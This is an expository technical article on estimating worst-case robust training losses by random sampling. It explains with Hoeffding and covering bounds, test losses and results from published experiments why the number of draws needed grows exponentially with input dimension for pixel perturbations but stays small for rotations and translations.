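# Monte Carlo estimation of robust training objectives in high dimensions

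## The robust objective and the error of a Monte Carlo average

Robust training fits a machine-learning model so that small changes to an input do not spoil the output. Interest grew after 2013, when researchers showed that accurate image classifiers would mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Robust training replaces the loss on each training example with the worst loss that any permitted change to that example could cause. For most neural networks nobody can compute that worst loss exactly, so one family of methods estimates it by trying random changes.

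The error of an average over random draws shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws, however many features the input has. But the number of draws needed to come near the worst case can grow exponentially with the number of features. Whether sampling can train robust image models depends largely on which of these results applies to the method.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

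A model has p adjustable parameters, collected in a vector θ, and a loss L(θ, z) that is small when the model predicts the example z well. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over M training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L(\theta, z_i).$$

Least-squares regression and logistic classification both have this form, and Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, derives both from maximum likelihood. The robust objective puts a maximum inside the average:

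$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|u\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, z_i+u).$$

The perturbation u has m coordinates, and the perturbation set is a ball of radius ε in some norm. For images, the usual choice is the maximum norm, which allows each pixel value to change by at most ε.

There is a second way to write down the same worry. Treat the training set as M small piles of probability, each of mass 1/M, and let an adversary move the mass around, subject to a budget on the average distance moved. The least average cost of turning one distribution P into another distribution Q is the Wasserstein distance. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2022), in *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

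$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\zeta)\sim\pi}\,[c(\xi,\zeta)],$$

where π runs over all joint distributions with marginals P and Q, and c is the cost of moving a unit of mass from ξ to ζ. The distributions within distance ε of the training data form a Wasserstein ball, and distributionally robust training minimises the largest expected loss over that ball.

An adversary with an average budget can do at least as much harm as one with a limit on each example, because it can concentrate its budget on the most fragile examples. Piat, Fadili and colleagues prove in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization* that the distributional objective exceeds the pointwise one by at most a constant times ε. This justifies substituting one for the other when ε is small, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary, non-robust loss also lies within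 lε of the distributional objective if the loss changes by at most l per unit of distance.

Nor does the change of form remove the difficult step. The distributional problem is linear in the unknown distribution, which sounds promising, but it has infinitely many dimensions. Duality turns it into a finite problem,

$$\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(L(\theta,z')-\gamma\, c(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

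and the maximum over perturbed inputs is back, now with a penalty on distance in place of a hard limit.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

For a neural network, the loss is generally not concave in u. It has many local peaks, so a method that climbs uphill can stop at one that isn't the highest. Piat and colleagues note that finding the maximum is NP-hard for networks with some common activations, including ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every such case in polynomial time.

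The standard practical answer is PGD adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made popular in 2017. For each example it starts from a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step uphill and projects the result back onto the ball. With the maximum norm and step size α the update is

$$u \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(u+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_u L(\theta,z+u)\big).$$

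After several steps, often around ten, the method updates θ on the perturbed example as if it were an ordinary one. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that the loss found by adversarial training is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the user cannot tell from the procedure how far below the maximum it has stopped. Even so, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, judge that adversarial training has arguably had the greatest practical success of any defence, in a field where stronger attacks later broke many of the heuristic ones. Sampling methods therefore compete with a procedure that works fairly well without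 a proof, and their main attraction is that random draws come with error bounds.

### The error of an average

Let f(u) be any number that depends on a random perturbation u, for instance 1 if the model misclassifies z + u and 0 if it does not. Write μ for the average of f over the whole ball. Monte Carlo estimation draws N independent perturbations and takes the mean

$$\hat\mu_N=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(u_k).$$

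The expected value of this estimate is μ. The variances of independent quantities add, so if a single value f(u) has variance σ², the sum of N values has variance Nσ² and their mean has variance σ²/N. The typical error is therefore σ/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, turns this into a guarantee for a finite N. If f always lies in an interval of length R, then

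$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu_N-\mu|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2Nt^2}{R^2}\right).$$

Suppose a user wants to estimate the fraction of misclassified perturbations to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. Then R = 1 and t = 0.01, and the right-hand side falls to 0.05 when N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,445 draws. Estimating the fraction to within 0.1 would take only 185 draws.

The dimension m does not appear in this calculation because the proof uses only the values f(u₁), …, f(u_N), which are single real numbers whether u has eight coordinates or a hundred thousand. A random sample only has to represent the ball on average, whereas a regular grid has to cover it. Even two grid points along each axis make 2^m points, which is about 10^236 for an image of 784 pixels.

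### What the bound leaves open

The R in the formula can depend on the dimension. If f is the sum of m coordinates, each between −1 and 1, then R = 2m and the required N grows as m². If f is their mean, R stays at 2. R can grow much faster for the soft maximum, which smooths the worst case by averaging an exponential of the loss. Its range is exponential in the spread of the loss divided by the temperature. "Dimension-free" describes only how the error falls with N, so the constant in front can still be large.

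An estimate can also have a small absolute error but a large relative error. If a model fails on one perturbation in a million, the 18,445 draws computed above have about a 98% chance of missing every failure, which makes the estimate exactly zero. The absolute error is then one millionth, far below the tolerance of 0.01, but the relative error is 100%, and an adversary needs only one perturbation that the sample missed. For a failure rate q, the relative error is about 1/√(qN), so estimating a rate of one in a million to within a tenth of its value takes around 100 million draws.

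Wang and colleagues train on the average loss under random noise and find that a single perturbation per example is often accurate enough. Inputs with frequent failures dominate the overall average, and the errors on the rest cancel across a large training set because each estimate is unbiased. This reasoning holds for averages but not for maxima, because a perturbation drawn from inside the ball can never produce a loss above the true maximum. The highest sampled loss therefore underestimates the maximum on every example, and these errors do not cancel because they all have the same sign.

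Then there is the choice of θ. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before the draws, whereas training picks the model after seeing them. Among a great many candidate models, some will do better on those N perturbations than on the ball as a whole, and training will tend to find them. The usual remedy is to cover the parameter region with a fine net of points, apply the inequality at each point and add up the failure probabilities. The number of points grows exponentially with p, and its logarithm enters the bound. Piat and colleagues obtain in this way an error that contains the factor

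$$\sqrt{\frac{(p+t)\log N}{2N}},$$

with a failure probability of at most 2/N^t. For a model with a million parameters, bringing this factor alone down to 0.01 takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ draws, against the 18,445 that sufficed for one fixed model. Bounds of this kind are often very pessimistic, so the figure says little about what happens in practice. It does show another route by which m can return. A first layer that connects 150,528 inputs to just 100 units has 15 million weights, and in such a network p grows with m.

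### Perturbations per example and training examples

All of the above concerns N, the number of perturbations drawn around one example. Papers on robust learning also give sample sizes for M, the number of training examples, which is easy to confuse with N partly because the notation varies. Wang and colleagues write N for the number of training examples, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write m. Increasing N takes more computing time, while increasing M requires collecting and labelling new data. They also address different problems. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks can reach 97% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 47% on the test images. The search for bad perturbations was already effective on the training set, so a better search would not have closed that gap.

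How large M must be depends heavily on the goal. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class problems in which the classifier may be any region of the input space. They measure how far the region chosen by adversarial training is from the best possible one (the Bayes classifier), using the Hausdorff distance, which records the worst discrepancy at any point. With unlimited data, this distance is at most of order √ε, and at most of order ε when the true boundary is smooth. The exponent does not depend on m, while an earlier bound by two of the same authors was much weaker, of order ε^(1/(m+2)).

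With finite data, the dimension m matters again. Placing the boundary correctly to within ε can be expected to require a training example in each of about 1/ε^m balls of radius ε. Morris and colleagues suggest heuristically that the number of training examples M should be at least of order log(1/ε)/ε^m. Their proof requires more, at most 1/ε^(3m). For data scaled to unit size with ε = 0.1 and m = 8, ignoring constants, the heuristic gives about 230 million examples and the proof's upper figure is 10²⁴. For m = 784, even the heuristic gives more than 10^784.

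Research on Wasserstein robustness began with a similar obstacle and has partly removed it. The early argument relied on a ball large enough to contain the true data distribution, so that the robust loss on the training set would bound the true expected loss from above. But M points in m dimensions leave gaps of size about M^(−1/m), and *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026) describes this rate as unavoidable in general. With 60,000 examples, it equals 0.25 for m = 8 and 0.986 for m = 784, compared with 1 for a single example.

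The dimension-dependent rate can be avoided because the guarantee doesn't require containing the true distribution. Containing it would control the average of every smooth function at once, but a user cares only about the losses that the model family can produce. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, proved guarantees without this rate. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, dropped several restrictive assumptions and covered networks with ReLU activations. They proved that with a radius of order 1/√M, the robust loss on the training set is, with high probability, at least the true expected loss for all models in the family simultaneously. The result for simpler models is older and simpler, and *Wasserstein Distributionally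 Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) has the same M^(−1/2) rate for a Lipschitz loss applied to a linear predictor.

Le and Malick's constants grow as √p. As with N, this growth comes from covering all parameters at once. Their theorem also requires M to exceed a multiple of p, and that multiple includes a factor of about 37,000 in addition to any terms for the loss or the data. Image networks often have more parameters than training images, so the theorem as stated probably does not apply to them. The guarantee also concerns the ordinary expected loss, with a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, whereas an adversary's ε does not shrink.

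Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the number of examples needed to learn against a fixed adversary. Their bound depends on the VC dimension v of the family of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family makes no robust errors, then on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/a examples are enough to reach a robust error of at most a with probability 1 − δ. Without that assumption, the denominator becomes a², and the error is measured relative to the best classifier in the family. These rates match those of ordinary learning up to constant factors, and they hold for every perturbation set.

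Their method trains a robust classifier on each random subset of the data, keeping each example with probability one half, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The proof for the error-free case bounds the number of fragile examples, where example i is fragile if the vote trained without it errs on some perturbation of i. At least half of the classifiers trained without i err at that point. Those trained with i never do, because they fit every perturbation of their own training examples, so an error there implies that i was missing from the subset. Many fragile examples would require the family of classifiers to produce many different error patterns. The VC dimension limits how many it can produce, so at most 60v of the M examples can be fragile.

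*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that adversarial learning can need arbitrarily many more examples than ordinary learning, and can even be impossible. This is compatible with the result above, because the negative results hold for plain minimisation of the robust objective and for any learner that must return a member of the original family. A vote among members need not belong to the family, so the negative results do not apply to it. Adversarial training in its usual form is plain minimisation, however, so it can still fail. Equal worst-case rates are also compatible with the gap on CIFAR-10, because on a particular distribution ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than its worst case, while robust learning does not.

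The exponential figures of Morris and colleagues are consistent with this, since they allow every region as a classifier, a family with infinite VC dimension, and require accuracy at every point of the boundary. Linear classifiers on m inputs have VC dimension m + 1, so their data requirement grows only linearly with dimension. I would not use either result to predict the data requirement of image networks, which lie somewhere between these extremes.

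### A test loss with a known maximum

Every result on M above takes the inner maximum as given. Hanneke and Shaeiri, for example, assume a procedure that minimises the exact robust loss on each subset. Whether random draws can supply that maximum is a question about N alone, and a very simple loss is enough to study it. The linear test loss has no parameters and a single example:

$$L(u)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_j,\qquad u_j \text{ uniform on } [-1,1].$$

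The perturbation set is the cube of all u with coordinates between −1 and 1, which is a ball of radius 1 in the maximum norm. The average loss is 0. The true maximum is 1, at the corner where every coordinate equals 1, and a single gradient is enough to find it. An adversary who follows gradients can therefore maximize this loss easily in any dimension, so any difficulty with random sampling comes from the sampling itself.

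Four values of m cover data from small tables to photographs. A table with eight measurements in each row gives m = 8. MNIST's handwritten digits have 28 by 28 grey pixels, which gives 784. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072, and ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours give 150,528. Each coordinate has variance 1/3, so the loss has variance 1/(3m). The numbers of draws in the results table come from the normal approximation.

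| Data set | m | Standard deviation of the loss | Draws for an average within 0.01, at 95% confidence | Standard deviations from average to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-column table | 8 | 0.204 | 1,601 | 4.9 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0206 | 17 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.0104 | 5 | 96 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0015 | 1 | 672 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, which is 2, so it gives 73,778 draws for every row. The number actually needed falls as m grows, because the mean of many independent coordinates hardly varies. For an input the size of an ImageNet photograph, one random perturbation is enough to estimate the average loss almost exactly. The loss at that perturbation is almost certainly within 0.01 of zero, while the worst perturbation in the same cube has a loss of 1.

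## Taking the largest loss among N random perturbations

One way to aim at the maximum instead of the average is to draw the same N perturbations and keep only the highest loss:

$$\hat L_N=\max_{k\le N} L(\theta,z+u_k).$$

The largest-of-N estimate requires no gradients, only N forward passes through the network. No sampled loss can exceed the true maximum, so any error is an underestimate, and each extra draw either raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged.

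If a fraction q of the perturbation set has a loss above some level, all N draws miss that part with probability (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−qN). About 3/q draws therefore find it with 95% probability, whatever the dimension m. After 500,000 draws, a user can be 95% confident that no more than six millionths of the perturbation set has a loss above the highest one found. But the draws do not show how high the loss rises within those six millionths, and that does depend on m.

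The shortfall can also distort training. Suppose two models have the same true maximum loss, but the bad region fills a thousandth of the ball for one and a billionth for the other. With N = 10,000, the samples will almost certainly hit the larger region and miss the smaller one. Training that minimises the estimate will then favour the model with the smaller region, although an adversary can harm both equally. Once a bad region is much smaller than 1/N of the ball, such training does little to remove it.

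### How the error falls with N

Suppose the loss changes by at most l per unit of distance, and let u* be the worst perturbation in a ball of radius ε. Any draw within distance r of u* has a loss within lr of the maximum. The chance of such a draw depends on how much of the ball lies within r of u*.

Shrink the whole ball towards u* by the factor r/(2ε). The shrunken copy stays inside the original ball, because a ball is convex. No two points of the ball are more than 2ε apart, so every point of the copy lies within r of u*. The copy fills a fraction (r/2ε)^m of the ball, and N independent draws all miss it with probability at most exp(−N(r/2ε)^m). Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

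$$\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,z+u)-\hat L_N\ \le\ 2\varepsilon l\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove the same bound for a search method that does at least as well as random draws. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) still uses the bound for pure random search as a baseline. Halving the bound takes 2^m times as many draws, which is 256 times as many for m = 8 and about 10^236 times as many for m = 784, whereas halving the standard error of an average takes four times as many.

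Piat and colleagues reject this estimator for that reason. They write that N random points achieve a rate of N^(−1/m) and that "essentially, this cannot be improved". Malherbe and Vayatis prove a precise version of this claim. For every rule that picks N points, including rules that learn from earlier evaluations, there is a function with the same Lipschitz constant for which the expected gap between the true maximum and the largest value found is at least of order N^(−1/m). The functions in their proof are flat except for one narrow spike. N points in m dimensions must leave a hole of radius about N^(−1/m), and the spike sits in that hole. Gradients would not help either, since they are zero outside the spike.

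Malherbe and Vayatis concede that such spikes are of little practical interest, but a much better-behaved function has the same rate under random sampling. It is defined on the same cube as the linear test loss, with the smallest coordinate in place of the mean of the coordinates. The maximum is still 1, at the same corner, and the loss still changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in the maximum norm. The function is also concave, so an uphill method cannot get stuck on a lower peak. A random draw comes within g of the maximum only if every coordinate exceeds 1 − g, which has probability (g/2)^m. This is exactly the fraction in the covering argument, so neither the exponent nor the constant in the bound can be improved for random draws.

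### The linear test loss with 500,000 draws

The mean of the coordinates is easier to maximise by sampling than the smallest coordinate, because a draw can make up for a few low coordinates with high ones elsewhere. For m = 8 the probabilities have an exact formula. Let v_j = (1 − u_j)/2, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The loss is at least t when the sum of the v_j is at most a = m(1 − t)/2, and for a ≤ 1 this has probability

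$$\Pr(L\ge t)=\frac{a^m}{m!}.$$

The level exceeded by one draw in 500,000 satisfies a⁸/40,320 = 1/500,000, which gives a = 0.73 and t = 1 − 2a/8 = 0.82. The largest loss among 500,000 draws is therefore typically about 82% of the true maximum.

For half the maximum, a equals 2, and the formula must subtract the part of the region that lies outside the cube. The probability becomes (2⁸ − 8)/40,320 = 0.00615, or one draw in 163. A 95% chance of reaching half the maximum requires 486 draws. Reaching 90% of the maximum takes about 62 million draws on average.

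For large m, the mean is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation 1/√(3m). One draw in 500,000 from a normal distribution lies more than 4.61 standard deviations above the average, so the largest value found is about 4.61/√(3m).

Half the maximum is too far out for the normal approximation, at 24 standard deviations for m = 784. A bound due to Herman Chernoff works at any distance. For every λ > 0,

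$$\Pr(L\ge t)\ \le\ e^{-\lambda m t}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda u_1}\Big)^m=\exp\!\Big(-m\Big[\lambda t-\ln\frac{\sinh\lambda}{\lambda}\Big]\Big).$$

The bound is tightest when coth λ − 1/λ = t. For t = 1/2, the solution is λ = 1.797, and the expression in square brackets equals 0.4086. The probability that a single draw reaches half the maximum is therefore at most e^(−0.4086m) = 10^(−0.1775m), so the average number of draws needed is at least 10^(0.1775m).

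| m | Largest loss among 500,000 draws (true maximum 1) | Draws to reach half the maximum | The same, if the loss is the smallest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 163 | 65,536 |
| 784 | 0.095 | 10^139 | 10^472 |
| 3,072 | 0.048 | 10^545 | 10^1,850 |
| 150,528 | 0.0069 | 10^26,714 | 10^90,627 |

The entries of 10^139 and above in the third column are lower bounds. Multiplying them by 0.79√(2πm) gives a sharper estimate, which raises 10^139 to about 10^141. This formula is reasonably accurate even for m = 8, where it gives 147 draws and the exact number is 163.

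A larger computing budget hardly improves the estimate for images. With m = 784, doubling the largest loss found from 0.095 to 0.19 would take around 10^20 draws per training example. On a table with eight columns, a few hundred draws give a usable estimate, so success on small tables is weak evidence that the method works on images.

### Why random directions miss the gradient

The gradient of the test loss points along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), and a perturbation raises the loss only through its component in that direction. The squared cosines of the angles between a vector and m perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared cosine averages 1/m and a typical cosine is about 1/√m in size. For MNIST, where m = 784, this is 0.036, an angle of 88 degrees. Among 500,000 draws, the smallest angle to the gradient is about 80 degrees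 on MNIST and 89.3 degrees on an ImageNet photograph. Even then, almost all of the perturbation's length lies in directions that don't change the loss.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, used this geometry to prove a theorem about image classifiers. They compared the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label with the shortest one inside a random s-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier with two classes and weight vector w, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of w. Inside the subspace, the length of w is replaced by the length of its projection onto the subspace, which is about √(s/m) times as long. The shortest perturbation there is therefore about √(m/s) times as long. Along a single random line (s = 1), the factor is of order √m, and √m is 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

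The factor of √m in distance becomes an exponential factor in the number of draws. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies ε/2 from the center of a Euclidean ball of radius ε, so that an adversary can reach it with half its budget. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − 1/4) ε ≈ 0.866ε. It therefore fills at most 0.866^m of the original ball's volume, which is about 10^(−49) for m = 784.

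Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to neural networks, whose decision boundaries are curved, on the condition that the curvature is small. They tested the prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, using random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case.

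On ImageNet, this supports the √(m/s) law for subspaces with between about 1,500 and 38,000 dimensions. For a single random direction, the proof requires a much flatter boundary, with a radius of curvature at least 5m times the adversarial distance. That is about 750,000 times on ImageNet, and another constant makes the condition stricter still. Fawzi and colleagues judged the curvature from two-dimensional slices and found the assumption plausible for subspaces of about a thousandth of all dimensions, or roughly 150 on ImageNet. They also show one image whose label changed only when the random noise was clearly visible and far larger than the adversarial perturbation.

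In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) later extended the analysis to noise drawn uniformly from balls in other norms and to correlated Gaussian noise. They reported that the bounds accurately predict the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often PGD attacks succeed when they can change each image only within a random subspace, with s of the input's m dimensions. They tested a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, drawing a new subspace for each image. The success rate depended almost entirely on εs/m under the maximum norm and on ε√(s/m) under the Euclidean norm. A linear model predicts both relationships. For example, on the test loss, an adversary who controls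 s of the m coordinates can raise the mean to exactly s/m. Success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the dimensions.

In these experiments, the attacker optimises inside a random subspace. The results suggest that networks respond to small perturbations much as a linear function would. The experiments don't measure how many random draws would find the same perturbation, but that number is known for a linear function.

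### Wide and narrow bad regions

The number of random draws needed to find a high-loss perturbation depends on the volume of the region where the loss is high, and the dimension matters only through its effect on that volume. A neural network is not the mean of its inputs, so it may need more or fewer draws than the mean does.

If the loss is the largest coordinate of u instead of the mean, the maximum and the Lipschitz constant are unchanged, but a single draw exceeds half the maximum with probability 1 − (3/4)^m. This probability is 90% for m = 8 and practically 1 for images, so a high dimension makes random search easier for this loss. If the loss is the smallest coordinate, reaching half the maximum for m = 784 takes 10^472 draws, compared with 10^139 for the mean. All three losses have the same Lipschitz constant, so knowing a network's Lipschitz constant is not enough to determine which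 case applies.

Even among linear losses, how close random draws come to the maximum depends on the weights. With a weight w_j on each coordinate, the maximum over the cube is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, and the standard deviation is ‖w‖₂/√3. The maximum is therefore √3‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations above the average, and (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)² acts as an effective number of coordinates. This number equals m when all weights have the same size, as in the test loss. If a network's loss depended on only three pixel values, the number would be at most 3, and the best of a dozen or so draws would usually reach half the maximum.

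Evidence from image networks suggests that error regions look locally like one side of a flat boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) plots two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error found with Gaussian noise and an error found by PGD, where the two errors lie in one connected region that resembles a half-space. If the boundary is flat and noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33σ from the clean image. The noise has length about σ√m, or 388σ on ImageNet, so occasional errors under heavy noise imply that there are adversarial examples much closer to the clean image than the noisy images are.

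The half-space picture also helps explain an earlier finding, cited in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), that adversarial examples form a dense region yet occupy a negligible fraction of the input space. A slice cut off a high-dimensional ball has both properties. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that in two ResNet-50 networks, one of them adversarially trained, the distance to the boundary rose with each further adversarial direction, though less than proportionally. So an image has many adversarial directions, but the later ones require longer perturbations.

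The linear approximation fits ordinary networks better than robust ones. In the 2019 comparison, the adversarially trained model deviated most from the linear relation, and its boundary was farther away than its error rate under noise implied. For such a model, the gap between random and adversarial perturbations is smaller than the linear calculation predicts. The exact exponents in the table are therefore less reliable for models late in robust training, but an exponent of 139 would have to shrink by more than 90% before random search became practical.

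Using the loss values found so far to guide the draws doesn't help much either. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that one family of such methods quickly becomes pure random search as the dimension grows.

### Rotations and translations

In all these results, m is the dimension of the perturbation. It equals the number of pixel values only when the adversary may change each one separately. A camera that tilts or shifts slightly changes nearly every pixel value of a photograph, but an angle and two offsets describe the change. Here m = 3, so halving the gap in the covering bound takes eight times as many draws, however large the image is.

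Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied this case. Their adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size, which means 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for their ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels. They compared three ways to find a bad transformation:

- a grid of five positions in each direction and 31 angles, which makes 775 combinations;
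- the worst of ten random transformations, which is the largest-of-N estimate with N = 10;
- 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on the three parameters.

On CIFAR-10, a standard network classified 92.6% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 2.8% under the grid search, 20.1% under ten random draws and 62.7% under 200 steps of gradient ascent. A single random transformation lowered accuracy slightly more than gradient ascent did, to 60.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 31.4% under the grid search, 47.8% under ten random draws and 63.1% under gradient ascent.

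This is the reverse of the usual result for pixel perturbations, where gradient methods reliably find high losses. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of angle and shift, and found many low local peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck. On MNIST they found fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. Neither affects random draws, and there is little space to search in three dimensions.

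Ten draws still missed many bad transformations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.1%. If the 39% failure rate applied equally to every image, accuracy after ten independent draws would be 0.6093^10, or 0.7%, so failures are concentrated on fragile images. An image misclassified under a fifth of all transformations has about an 11% chance of being classified correctly on all ten draws, but one misclassified under a hundredth has a 90% chance. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images were misclassified at only a few grid points, although a substantial share failed on a fifth of the grid or more.

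They then trained against the same random search. For each training example, they drew ten transformations, computed the loss on each, and updated the network only on the one with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long as standard training. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks, with ordinary augmentation (one random transformation per example) for comparison.

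| Training | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, unperturbed | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random transformation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation accounts for most of the gain, and training on the worst of ten perturbations adds another ten points. On ImageNet, augmentation barely helps against the grid and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, while worst-of-ten training gains 21 points against the grid without lowering accuracy on unperturbed images. When Engstrom and colleagues also classified each test image by a vote over the network's predictions on several random transformations of it, their best accuracy against the grid rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

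The grid results are also too optimistic, because a grid is still a finite sample of the perturbation set. On ImageNet, neighbouring grid positions are 12 pixels apart, and a worse transformation may lie between them. The results are still direct evidence that largest-of-N training can work on full-sized photographs when the perturbation has few parameters. PGD training on pixel perturbations did not give the same protection, and a network trained that way on CIFAR-10 scored only 6.0% against the grid.

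*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and translations, and used the worst of several random draws as one of its defences. Newer networks are still sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the internal representation of about 40% of test images in large models such as DINO-v2. Models built to withstand cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, still failed on 11% of images under realistic one-pixel shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns the network instead of the training procedure. Its image transformer had higher worst-case accuracy on ImageNet under realistic shifts than several standard transformers of roughly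 similar size. The evaluation searches over only two offsets, so it can be far more thorough than any search over pixel perturbations.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, apply the same idea to weather. A generative model learns how snow or rain changes a picture, and the adversary chooses the inputs that control this change rather than setting individual pixel values directly. The researchers trained small networks on 19,610 clear images of traffic signs and compared three ways to choose the weather for each example: one random draw, the worst of ten draws, and ten steps of gradient ascent. Accuracy was 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8%, respectively, under the heaviest snow, and 59.2%, 59.5% and 62.8% under the heaviest rain.

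Taking the worst of ten thus gained at most 0.3 points over a single draw, for about ten times the work in the inner search. Gradient ascent had a clearer advantage in rain when the training weather was milder, scoring 70.2% against 66.1% for one draw (p = 0.016 over five training runs). However, the test images show fixed samples of snow and rain rather than the result of a search for the worst weather for each sign. The scores therefore measure average performance in bad weather, and training on a single random draw per example already suits that objective. They do not show whether the worst of ten would have helped against an adversary who chooses the weather.

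## The soft maximum and how dimension returns through the temperature

The largest-of-N estimate uses only the largest sampled loss. Piat and colleagues instead average an exponential of all N losses, so that high losses count for far more than low ones. At any fixed setting, the sampling error of the resulting soft maximum falls as 1/√N in every dimension. But the soft maximum lies below the true maximum by an amount that depends on m, and closing that gap brings back the exponential growth.

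### A maximum over distributions

The largest loss in the perturbation set is also the largest average loss that any probability distribution μ on the set can produce, because the best μ puts all its mass on the worst perturbation. Piat and colleagues subtract a penalty from this average:

$$S_\tau=\max_{\mu}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mu}\,L(\theta,z+u)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,U)\Big\}.$$

Here U is the uniform distribution on the perturbation set, and KL is the relative entropy. This is the average under μ of the logarithm of μ's density relative to U. It is zero when μ is uniform and infinite when μ is concentrated at a single point, so the penalty forces μ to spread out. Logarithms in this section are natural, so relative entropy is measured in nats.

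The solution is the Gibbs distribution G, whose density relative to U is

$$\rho(u)=\frac{\exp(L(\theta,z+u)/\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_U\exp(L/\tau)}.$$

To see why, solve this equation for L and put the result into the penalised average. For every μ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu L-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|U)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_U\,e^{L/\tau}-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|G).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on μ. The second is never positive and vanishes only when μ = G. The maximum is therefore

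$$S_\tau=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_U\exp\!\left(\frac{L(\theta,z+u)}{\tau}\right).$$

The search for a maximum has become the calculation of an average, which random draws can estimate:

$$\hat S_{\tau,N}=\tau\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(\frac{L(\theta,z+u_k)}{\tau}\right)\right).$$

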